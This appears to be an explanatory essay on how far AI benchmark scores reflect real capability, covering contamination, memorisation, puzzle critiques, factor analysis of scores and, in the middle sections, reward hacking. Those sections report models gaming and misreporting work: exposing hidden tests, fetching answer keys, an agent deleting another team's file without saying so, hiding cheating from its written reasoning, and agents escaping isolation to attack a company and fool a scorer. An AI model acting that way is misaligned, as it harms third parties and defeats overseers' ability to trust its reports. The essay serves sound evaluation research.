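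*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as writing alternate lines backwards, and told the models how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped, but open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled prompts, and counting those refusals as wrong answers would understate its mathematical ability.

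Some superficial changes to questions lower even strong models' scores. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in Thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop among the leading systems tested, although this mode was about as accurate as the standard one on clean text.

### Models that recite the test

The evidence so far comes from mathematics questions that have been public for years. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on newer coding tasks, using a benchmark called MaxxBench. Its designers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 known tasks, for example by demanding lowercase filenames, and updated the grading to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Strong models lose less when school mathematics questions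 get new names and numbers. Some of the loss on MaxxBench could come from the altered tasks being harder, a possibility that GSM1k's checks with humans and older models were designed to rule out for its own questions.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also seems to follow grading rules that it was never given. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, and the hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges, although the instructions didn't mention them. The model might have stated standard ranges from general knowledge of choral music, so this example alone proves little. But an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In an earlier study, Schaeffer and Räuker found that the newer model kept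 applying such a rule after they had edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain by general knowledge.

The strongest evidence comes from base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. The researchers gave four of them a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers, including one with the original misspelling "examble". Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of the coding benchmark HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K word for word. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

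The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every recited question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%. The adjusted score is a useful warning, but treating it as a measure of ability would wrongly assume that the model couldn't have solved any question it had memorised.

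The published figures allow a fairer comparison. On GSM8K, ERNIE got about 92% of the recited questions right and about 86% of the others. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, the figures were 99% and 97%. If the other questions were new to the model, memorising raised its scores only slightly. But the researchers counted a question as recited only if the model reproduced it and its answer exactly, so the model may well have seen the others too. Finding out how good it is would require newly written questions.

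### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, introduced in 2019, to make memorising useless. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the rule turns the first grid into the second, and has to apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the held-back puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing.

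By then, Chollet and his colleagues had been working on a successor for three years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that most of the first puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning, and that a program could solve many by brute force, trying huge numbers of possible rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) kept the grids and the example pairs but removed puzzles that brute force could solve and added ones that need longer chains of reasoning. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on it.

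The drop from 87.5% to 3.0% is misleading because the scores belong to different models. The first belongs to the o3 of December 2024 and the second to the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which ARC Prize measured at about 53% on the first version. The second version is also harder for people, who take about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Failing the harder puzzles doesn't mean that o3 lacked the ability to solve the easier ones. Even so, people could solve the new puzzles and o3 almost never could, so its success on the first version was a poor guide to how far its skill extended.

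The second version didn't stay difficult for AI systems for long either. The winners of its 2025 competition, which limits computing power, reached 24%, but in July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

One explanation is that developers fit their models to each version in turn. They can't memorise hidden puzzles, but they can generate thousands of similar ones and train on those. OpenAI had trained the December o3 on most of the public training puzzles, which are meant for that use. The other explanation is that models are getting better at working out unfamiliar rules, and do well on each version once they are good enough at this.

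Low scores on each new version are weak evidence for the first explanation. The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a new version will start with low scores even if models are improving generally. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, mastered the second version but did badly on the games of the third. The speed of later progress doesn't settle the matter either, since both better models and more effort by developers would speed up progress. A more telling experiment would be to write several different tests now, keep them all secret, and give them to models a year later. Models that had only fitted the known versions would do badly on the secret ones.

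### Defining a concept without being able to use it

The ARC designers compare models with people on tasks that are new to both. Most other exams for models were written for people, and Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, question whether we can learn anything about machines from such exams. In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it didn't. Models correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology about 94% of the time but often failed to recognise or produce examples of them.

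Mancoridis and colleagues explain why a short exam can work for people. Let f* be the correct understanding of a concept, and let H be the set of all the ways in which people understand or misunderstand it. An exam S is good enough if

for every f in H: if f agrees with f* on all of S, then f = f*.

In other words, every human misunderstanding leads to a mistake somewhere on the exam. A teacher can therefore test fractions with ten well-chosen questions, because pupils go wrong in a few familiar ways, such as adding the denominators. If a model can misunderstand fractions in a way that no pupil does, its misunderstanding lies outside H, and the model may still answer all ten questions correctly. The paper's term for this is a "potemkin", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

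The argument provides a precise reason to discount a model's success on a bar exam or an olympiad, but the size of the discount depends on how common such misunderstandings are, and the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. People can also define things they can't do, as most students of a foreign language know. A failure can mislead as easily as a success. Language models process text as chunks of letters, without sound, so finding a rhyme may be harder for them than understanding what a rhyme is.

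### Puzzles that nobody could solve

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid contaminated tests by giving models puzzles whose size could be increased step by step while the rules stayed the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Giving them the method didn't help. Many commentators took this as proof that the models' reasoning was fake.

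Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs made up of a client and a bodyguard have to cross a river in a small boat, and no client may be with another client's bodyguard unless their own is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across, but the test included such cases and counted them as failures. When the paper tested models only on solvable cases, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

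The apparent reversal is partly due to a bigger boat. A boat that holds four can take two pairs across, and one pair can return to fetch the next, which works for any number of pairs. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the large cases and replied that most models already failed with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves, so unsolvability doesn't explain the failure.

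The Tower of Hanoi has a different problem. A stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that models ran out of room to write the moves down. It estimates 10 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per move, after correcting an error in its first version. Some of the models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, which is enough for a complete list for 12 disks but not for 13. If a model rewrote the whole list so far at every step, as one reading of the instructions requires, it would exceed that limit at 7 disks.

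The limit can't explain every failure, because *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* still found models stumbling at around 8 disks. That takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens if the model lists them once. But the scoring rule makes such a failure look worse than it is, since one wrong move makes the whole answer count as wrong. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing 5 disks is 0.99^31, or 73%. At 8 disks the chance is 0.99^255, or 8%, and at 10 disks it is practically zero. The score collapses although the model's understanding and its error rate per move stay the same.

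The experiment found a real weakness, since a system that can't carry out 255 simple steps without a mistake is unreliable at long tasks. But this failure doesn't show that the model can't reason about the puzzle. The *Comment* reports that models could write a short program that solves 15 disks, although they may have remembered it from textbooks, where it is a standard exercise. To distinguish reasoning from recall, an evaluator could change the rules slightly, confirm that the puzzle still has a solution, and ask for a program instead of a list of moves.

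## Records of how the model reached its answers

A model can get the same score on a test by doing the task, by finding the answer somewhere, or by exploiting the scoring software. Changing the questions gives indirect evidence of which it did. Transcripts give more direct evidence for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, because the harness can record what the model wrote and did. Measurement theorists use the term "response processes" for evidence, such as these transcripts or the working a teacher asks pupils to show, about whether test-takers reach their answers by using the ability in question.

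### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

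METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol put code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
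|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, because the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The highest estimate is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also thinks the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

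Each rule makes a different assumption about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, succeeds honestly on two, fails honestly on two, and cheats on six. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 20% and assumes the model would have failed all six without cheating. Counting it as success gives 80% and assumes the model would have passed all six. Discarding the six gives 50% and assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the other four. This last assumption is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. Rogero's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), cites evidence that some models which don't cheat on standard tasks do so on harder versions.

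METR's usual rule makes sense for someone who wants to know how often a model will do a job acceptably. The rule may understate what the model could do without cheating. It can also overstate that ability, because any cheating METR misses counts as a success.

METR still concluded that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These are reasonable grounds, but much less direct than the measurement METR had set out to make.

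### Reading transcripts in bulk

Agent tests produce far more text than people can read, so researchers use language models to search the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in total. They had a language model check 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks and reviewed a sample of the flagged ones by hand. In eight cases the agent had found the official answer online. Some agents also wrote code that simply returned a plausible result to pass the tests.

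The transcripts also contained many reasons to doubt low scores. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had hit at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, though some of those agents would presumably have failed anyway. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1's score partly reflected its caution. Agents had instructions not to guess, and the model sometimes gave no answer even though it had found the right information, because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient.

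Kapoor and colleagues also discovered that a harness for a customer-service benchmark included test questions among its worked examples. They found this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the results. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) later reported three errors in their own leaderboard, and the maintainers confirmed them. The paper notes that people rarely recheck the code that records and scores runs once a leaderboard is public.

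Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a much higher rate of answer-finding on SWE-bench Pro, from an audit by Cursor, a company that sells coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that the model had retrieved the original fix in 63% of the successful ones, for example from the project's history or the web. The auditor didn't know which attempts had passed, according to gmagazine. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

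The 63% figure overstates how much the model depended on looking up fixes. The model passed about 637 of the 731 tasks (87.1%), and about 401 of those successes involved a retrieved fix, but its score fell by only about 103 tasks when its internet access was restricted. Even if it had looked up the fix for all 103 of those tasks, it still solved about three quarters of the 401 without access. Some of the 103 may also have been impossible to pass honestly, since OpenAI judged about 30% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken. However, the model may have remembered some fixes from training, which restricting internet access can't prevent. Cursor has its own model that competes with Opus, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

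Other teams have found similar leaks. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that one of the top models scored 21.48 points lower on a corrected version of the benchmark. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI developer Poolside, describes a model in training whose SWE-Bench Pro score rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Staff became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no similar jump, and they found that the model was retrieving the solutions from the project history.

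### Rates of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a score by exploiting the scoring procedure instead of doing the task. In December 2026 the AI security firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes a test of how often models do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

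| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, small differences mean little. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

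These rates come from scenarios chosen to test for reward hacking, so they don't measure what share of a model's score on another benchmark is undeserved. A model with a rate of 62.8% may have few chances to cheat on a well-built exam, and a model with a low rate may cheat more on very hard tasks.

Rates also vary with what researchers count. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts attempts to break the rules of its cybersecurity tests, whether or not they work. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models made such attempts, GPT-5.4 at a rate of 14.1%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes such figures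 as lower bounds because the institute's automated monitor may miss some cases. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of one set of METR's tasks.

AISI also manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. A score can therefore be sound even if the model often tries to cheat, provided someone has checked the transcripts.

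### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave well in an honesty test because it recognises the test. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness". Rogero describes an example from Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. In some runs the model worked out which benchmark it was facing, then looked for the answer key online and tried to decode it. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. METR likewise observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, but did not report how often it occurred.

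Anthropic's count covers only runs in which the model acted on its suspicion that it was being tested. A model can also recognise a test and carry on as normal, or recognise it without writing that down, so the count doesn't measure how often the model recognised a test.

Evaluation awareness makes test results a weaker guide to ordinary use because a test measures how a model behaves when there are clues that it is being tested, and ordinary work usually lacks those clues. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed on a task when they took steps to verify their results. If a model verified its work mainly when it suspected a test, it would perform worse for its users than it did on the test.

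Test results can also understate a model's capability if the model fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, AISI had found that some models could sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence yet that any did so spontaneously.

Some evidence suggests that models treat graders differently from users. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined what OpenAI's o3 does when a human's instructions conflict with what the grading software rewards. The model strongly favoured the grader, and this tendency grew as training progressed.

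A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens claims about what it can do less than claims about what it will usually do. A model that suspects a test still has to find the proof to prove a theorem. But a claim of general capability includes reliability under ordinary conditions, and awareness of testing could affect how reliable the model appears.

An evaluator could measure the effect by giving a model the same tasks with and without the clues and comparing the results. A transcript in which the model writes "this may be a test" doesn't show that it would otherwise have acted differently. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes AISI's similar criticism of a related field, that many tests for secret misbehaviour "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack control conditions.

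### Written reasoning and internal activations

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can make a reward hack obvious. Rogero quotes reasoning that an OpenAI model produced during training. It included the observation that the tests checked only whether the model's program reported success, a plan to skip the actual work, and the words "Let's hack." In Thaman's experiments, the reasoning included an explicit rationale for 72% of reward hacks.

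AISI found written reasoning less reliable, because the models it tested often didn't mention their cheating there. Claude Opus 4.7 varies how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it rarely wrote any for the actions AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway. Asking models afterwards didn't work well either. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, perhaps because some had misunderstood the rules.

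An admission in the reasoning is therefore good evidence of a hack, but how much the absence of one lowers the chance of a hack depends on how often hacks come with admissions. Suppose that 20% of a model's successes are hacks and that honest runs never contain an admission. If 72% of hacks come with one, a success without an admission has a 6.5% chance of being a hack. If only 20% do, the chance is 17%, barely lower than the original 20%.

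Developers can make this problem worse by penalising suspicious reasoning during training. Rogero cites an OpenAI experiment in which such training led models to disguise that reasoning while they continued to hack. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against its models' written reasoning.

A model's actions are often better evidence of how it reached an answer than its own explanation. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems with easy ways to cheat, such as editing the test files, and compared several ways of detecting cheating with human review. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. However, a model that recalls a memorised answer may leave no suspicious action for a judge to find.

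In such cases it might help to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's smaller models adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That explanation was wrong, but the trace showed that the model had a method for adding and wasn't just looking up the answer. This is useful evidence of competence that neither the answer nor the explanation could have provided. A two-digit sum is a very small task, though, and tracing a day's programming this way would be much harder.

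Outsiders often can't do this work. Studying activations requires access to the model's internals, which developers of commercial models rarely give. Developers may also hide the model's written reasoning or share only part of it. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because it lacked full access. METR got Sol's raw reasoning, but under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review METR's post before publication.

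### Cheating by capable models

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues against treating cheating as a sign that a model doesn't understand the task. The models METR tested showed that they knew their behaviour wasn't what users wanted, and they disavowed such strategies when asked. Clearer instructions didn't reliably help. In a set of METR results that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

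Cheating on a task can also take more skill than completing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Any points they gained this way would not show whether they could solve the test's problems, but the break-in was strong evidence that they could hack.

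## Statistical evidence for a general capability

Transcripts help researchers judge one model on one task at a time. Other researchers have looked for general capability in the scores of hundreds of models on many tests. They have found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, even across subjects as different as history and programming.

People show the same pattern. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. The average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports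 an average of 0.73 for language models.

### The one-factor model

The simplest way to describe such a pattern is with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. If we measure each score in standard deviations from the average model, then

score of model i on test j = λⱼ × gᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the model's position on the general factor, λⱼ is the test's loading (how strongly its scores follow the factor), and eᵢⱼ is a remainder for everything else that affects the score, such as practice on that kind of question. A model one standard deviation above average on the factor should score about 0.9 standard deviations above average on a test with a loading of 0.9. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The factor accounts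 for a share of each test's variance equal to the square of its loading, or 81% and 64% for these two tests.

*AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this model with its opposite, in which each benchmark measures a separate, uncorrelated ability. The paper calls this the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. The assumption predicts correlations near zero between benchmarks, but researchers find correlations far from zero.

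Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The models had been scored on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge and mathematics. Every correlation between tests was positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. However, the one-factor equation alone fitted the data poorly, so they had to add a narrower factor for knowledge and reading and let some pairs of tests share extra variation.

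Nine of the 12 tests came from the same multiple-choice exam, MMLU, so some of the high correlations are unsurprising. But scores on separate benchmarks were also correlated. The correlation was 0.69 between GSM8K, which consists of math problems, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can resolve ambiguous sentences.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reported a similar result in 2024. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), they ran a principal component analysis on seven benchmark scores for each of 77 models. Principal components are weighted sums of the scores, chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. The first component captured about 80% of the variation, and the first three captured 96.7%.

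Studies from 2026 also find one large dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, with every loading above 0.76. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even more dominant component, but in a much smaller sample. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which tests all models with the same harness.

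| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of all variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of shared variance |

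The last two figures leave out variation that is specific to one test, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. In Zhu's data, the first principal component captures 79.4% of all variance. The studies also use overlapping kinds of models and tests, so the six findings are not fully independent.

### Adjusting for size and release date

Larger models, which have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), usually do better on everything. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmark papers, suspected that the general factor mostly measured size. He used the scores of 4,395 openly available models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 sets of puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The puzzles include spotting sarcasm, parsing logical formulas and keeping track of objects as people swap them.

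The average correlation between puzzle sets was 0.64. For each set, Kearns fitted a curve that predicted a model's score from its size, and these curves explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores. When he removed the variation that size explained, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation, but a model that beats others of its size on one set still tends to beat them on the rest.

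Kearns then compared several factor models, each with five factors. When he used raw percentage scores and left out size, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and the next for 16%. His preferred model includes size and rescales the scores so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. In that model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concluded that the apparent dominant factor was a proxy for size.

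Kearns's results don't support such a strong conclusion. When he rescaled the scores but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included, so the rescaling alone had broken up the dominant factor. His method also allows the factors to correlate with one another, so there can be three sizeable factors even when good models have a strong tendency to be good at everything. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is a better guide to how much size matters.

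Kearns also tested how well each approach predicted new results. He left out one puzzle set at a time, fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on it, and tried to predict the highest 20%.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error | Without the worst-predicted set |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns's factors | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.473 | 0.99 |
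| Size alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

The difference between the two more elaborate methods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637), and a single puzzle set accounts for about 70% of it. Both methods did far better than size alone, even when that set is excluded. A model's scores on other tasks therefore contain a good deal of information that its size doesn't.

It is also debatable whether an analyst should adjust for model size. Children with more years of schooling do better in most subjects. If we adjusted their exam results for schooling, scores in different subjects would correlate less, but the children with more schooling would still know more. Likewise, if size makes models more capable in general, adjusting for it removes part of the general capability that the analyst is looking for.

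Developers rarely publish the sizes of the leading models, so Krakauer and Zhu adjusted for release date instead. After the adjustment, the share of variance explained by Krakauer's first component fell from 90% to 77%. The share explained by Zhu's first factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is large enough that the data are consistent with no fall. Zhu points out that the adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are trained with better data and methods.

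Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models appeared. But if four models had unrelated random scores on four tests, the first component would still typically explain around 60% of the variance, because there are so few models. Krakauer does warn that four models can't confirm the change.

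Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation beneath the general factor, but most of the negative correlation follows from the subtraction itself. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. Five remainders that vary equally and always add up to zero must have an average correlation of −1/4.

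Competition mathematics still correlated with hard science questions (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53). The arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs stay positively correlated, so these two may reflect narrower abilities, though the evidence is weak with only 19 models.

### When two tests of validity disagree

Zhu examined whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure anything that other benchmarks don't. Four of the study's 12 benchmarks were of this kind: GDPval, which compares models' answers on paid professional tasks; Terminal-Bench v2.1, which consists of command-line tasks; and two τ-Bench benchmarks, one on multi-step banking tasks and one on using tools. The others covered science, general knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions.

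Zhu used a copy of the leaderboard from 6 July 2026, which listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Zhu kept 421 that had enough scores, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results come from these 96. Before the analysis, Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and what would count as success for each.

| Hypothesis | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor has over 50% of shared variance | 74.5% | Supported |
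| It follows release date, and adjusting for date lowers its share by at least 15 points | It follows date, but its share falls by 14.9 points | Partly supported |
| The economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Only one factor passes the test | Not supported |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Squared error falls by 0.037 | Supported for linear methods |

The third hypothesis is about structure. Analysts usually keep a factor only if it is stronger than they would expect from random data of the same size. Even before Zhu adjusted for release date, the second-largest factor had a strength of 0.91, well below the maximum of about 1.57 that random data could produce. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But a harder coding test and a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers also loaded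 mainly on that factor, so "economic" would not describe it well.

To test the fourth hypothesis, which is about prediction, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the 11 explained about 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and three factors explained about 81%. The 95% interval for the improvement in squared error, 0.019 to 0.055, excludes zero. The three-factor description also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average, so the extra information isn't specific to economic tasks. With methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse, the simple average predicted better than the three factors.

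Both results can be correct, because a minor dimension can improve predictions a little and still be too weak to distinguish from noise in a sample of 96. Zhu therefore recommends that benchmark designers report a structural test and a predictive test, and state which of them supports their claim.

The 77% matters more than the extra four points for judging general capability, because an average of other tests, most of which don't resemble paid work, predicts a great deal about scores on tests that do. However, Zhu's test is easier than it sounds. When Terminal-Bench v2.1 was held out, another version of Terminal-Bench was still among the 11 predictors, and each τ-Bench test helped to predict the other. Withholding all the economic benchmarks at once would be a harder test, as Zhu acknowledges, and withholding closely related benchmarks too would make it harder still.

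### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Factor analysis works best when every model has taken every test, and few models have. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets around this by estimating how hard each benchmark is as well as how capable each model is. Its method comes from a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues that, as Zhu notes, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The expected score is

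score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If another model has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, we can estimate its capability at 150 and predict that it would score 88% on the easy one. We can then compare the two models on the same scale, even if they have taken few of the same benchmarks. Psychologists use almost the same curve to compare people who took different versions of an exam.

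The method assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's capability. When Epoch AI examined the variation in scores that general capability didn't explain, it found a second dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. They were stronger at agentic tasks, and weaker at vision and mathematics, than their overall level would suggest. Two models with the same index value can therefore suit different kinds of work.

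METR's time horizon uses a similar curve, but takes the difficulty of a task from the time skilled people need for it. If t is that time and h is the model's horizon, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))).

The chance of success is 50% when the task length t equals the horizon h, and b determines how fast it falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 8 hours and b = 0.6, a model should complete 77% of 2-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks. For an 80% success rate, tasks would have to be about 1.6 hours long. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to how long a task anyone could hand over without checking the work. It also measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, which may be minutes.

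Hours are easier to interpret than points on an index, but METR's tasks are mostly about software, and how long a task takes people may be a poor guide to its difficulty in other fields. A model could have a time horizon of many hours in programming and still fail to read a diagram that a person can read in seconds.

METR also has few very long tasks, so its estimates for the best models depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a model completes 80% of the longest tasks in a test, which take people 8 hours. Its horizon is about 40 hours if b is 0.6 and about 21 hours if b is 1. Without longer tasks, it is hard to tell which value of b is right. Cheating, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol three very different horizons, adds to this uncertainty.

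### How the choice of tests changes the ranking

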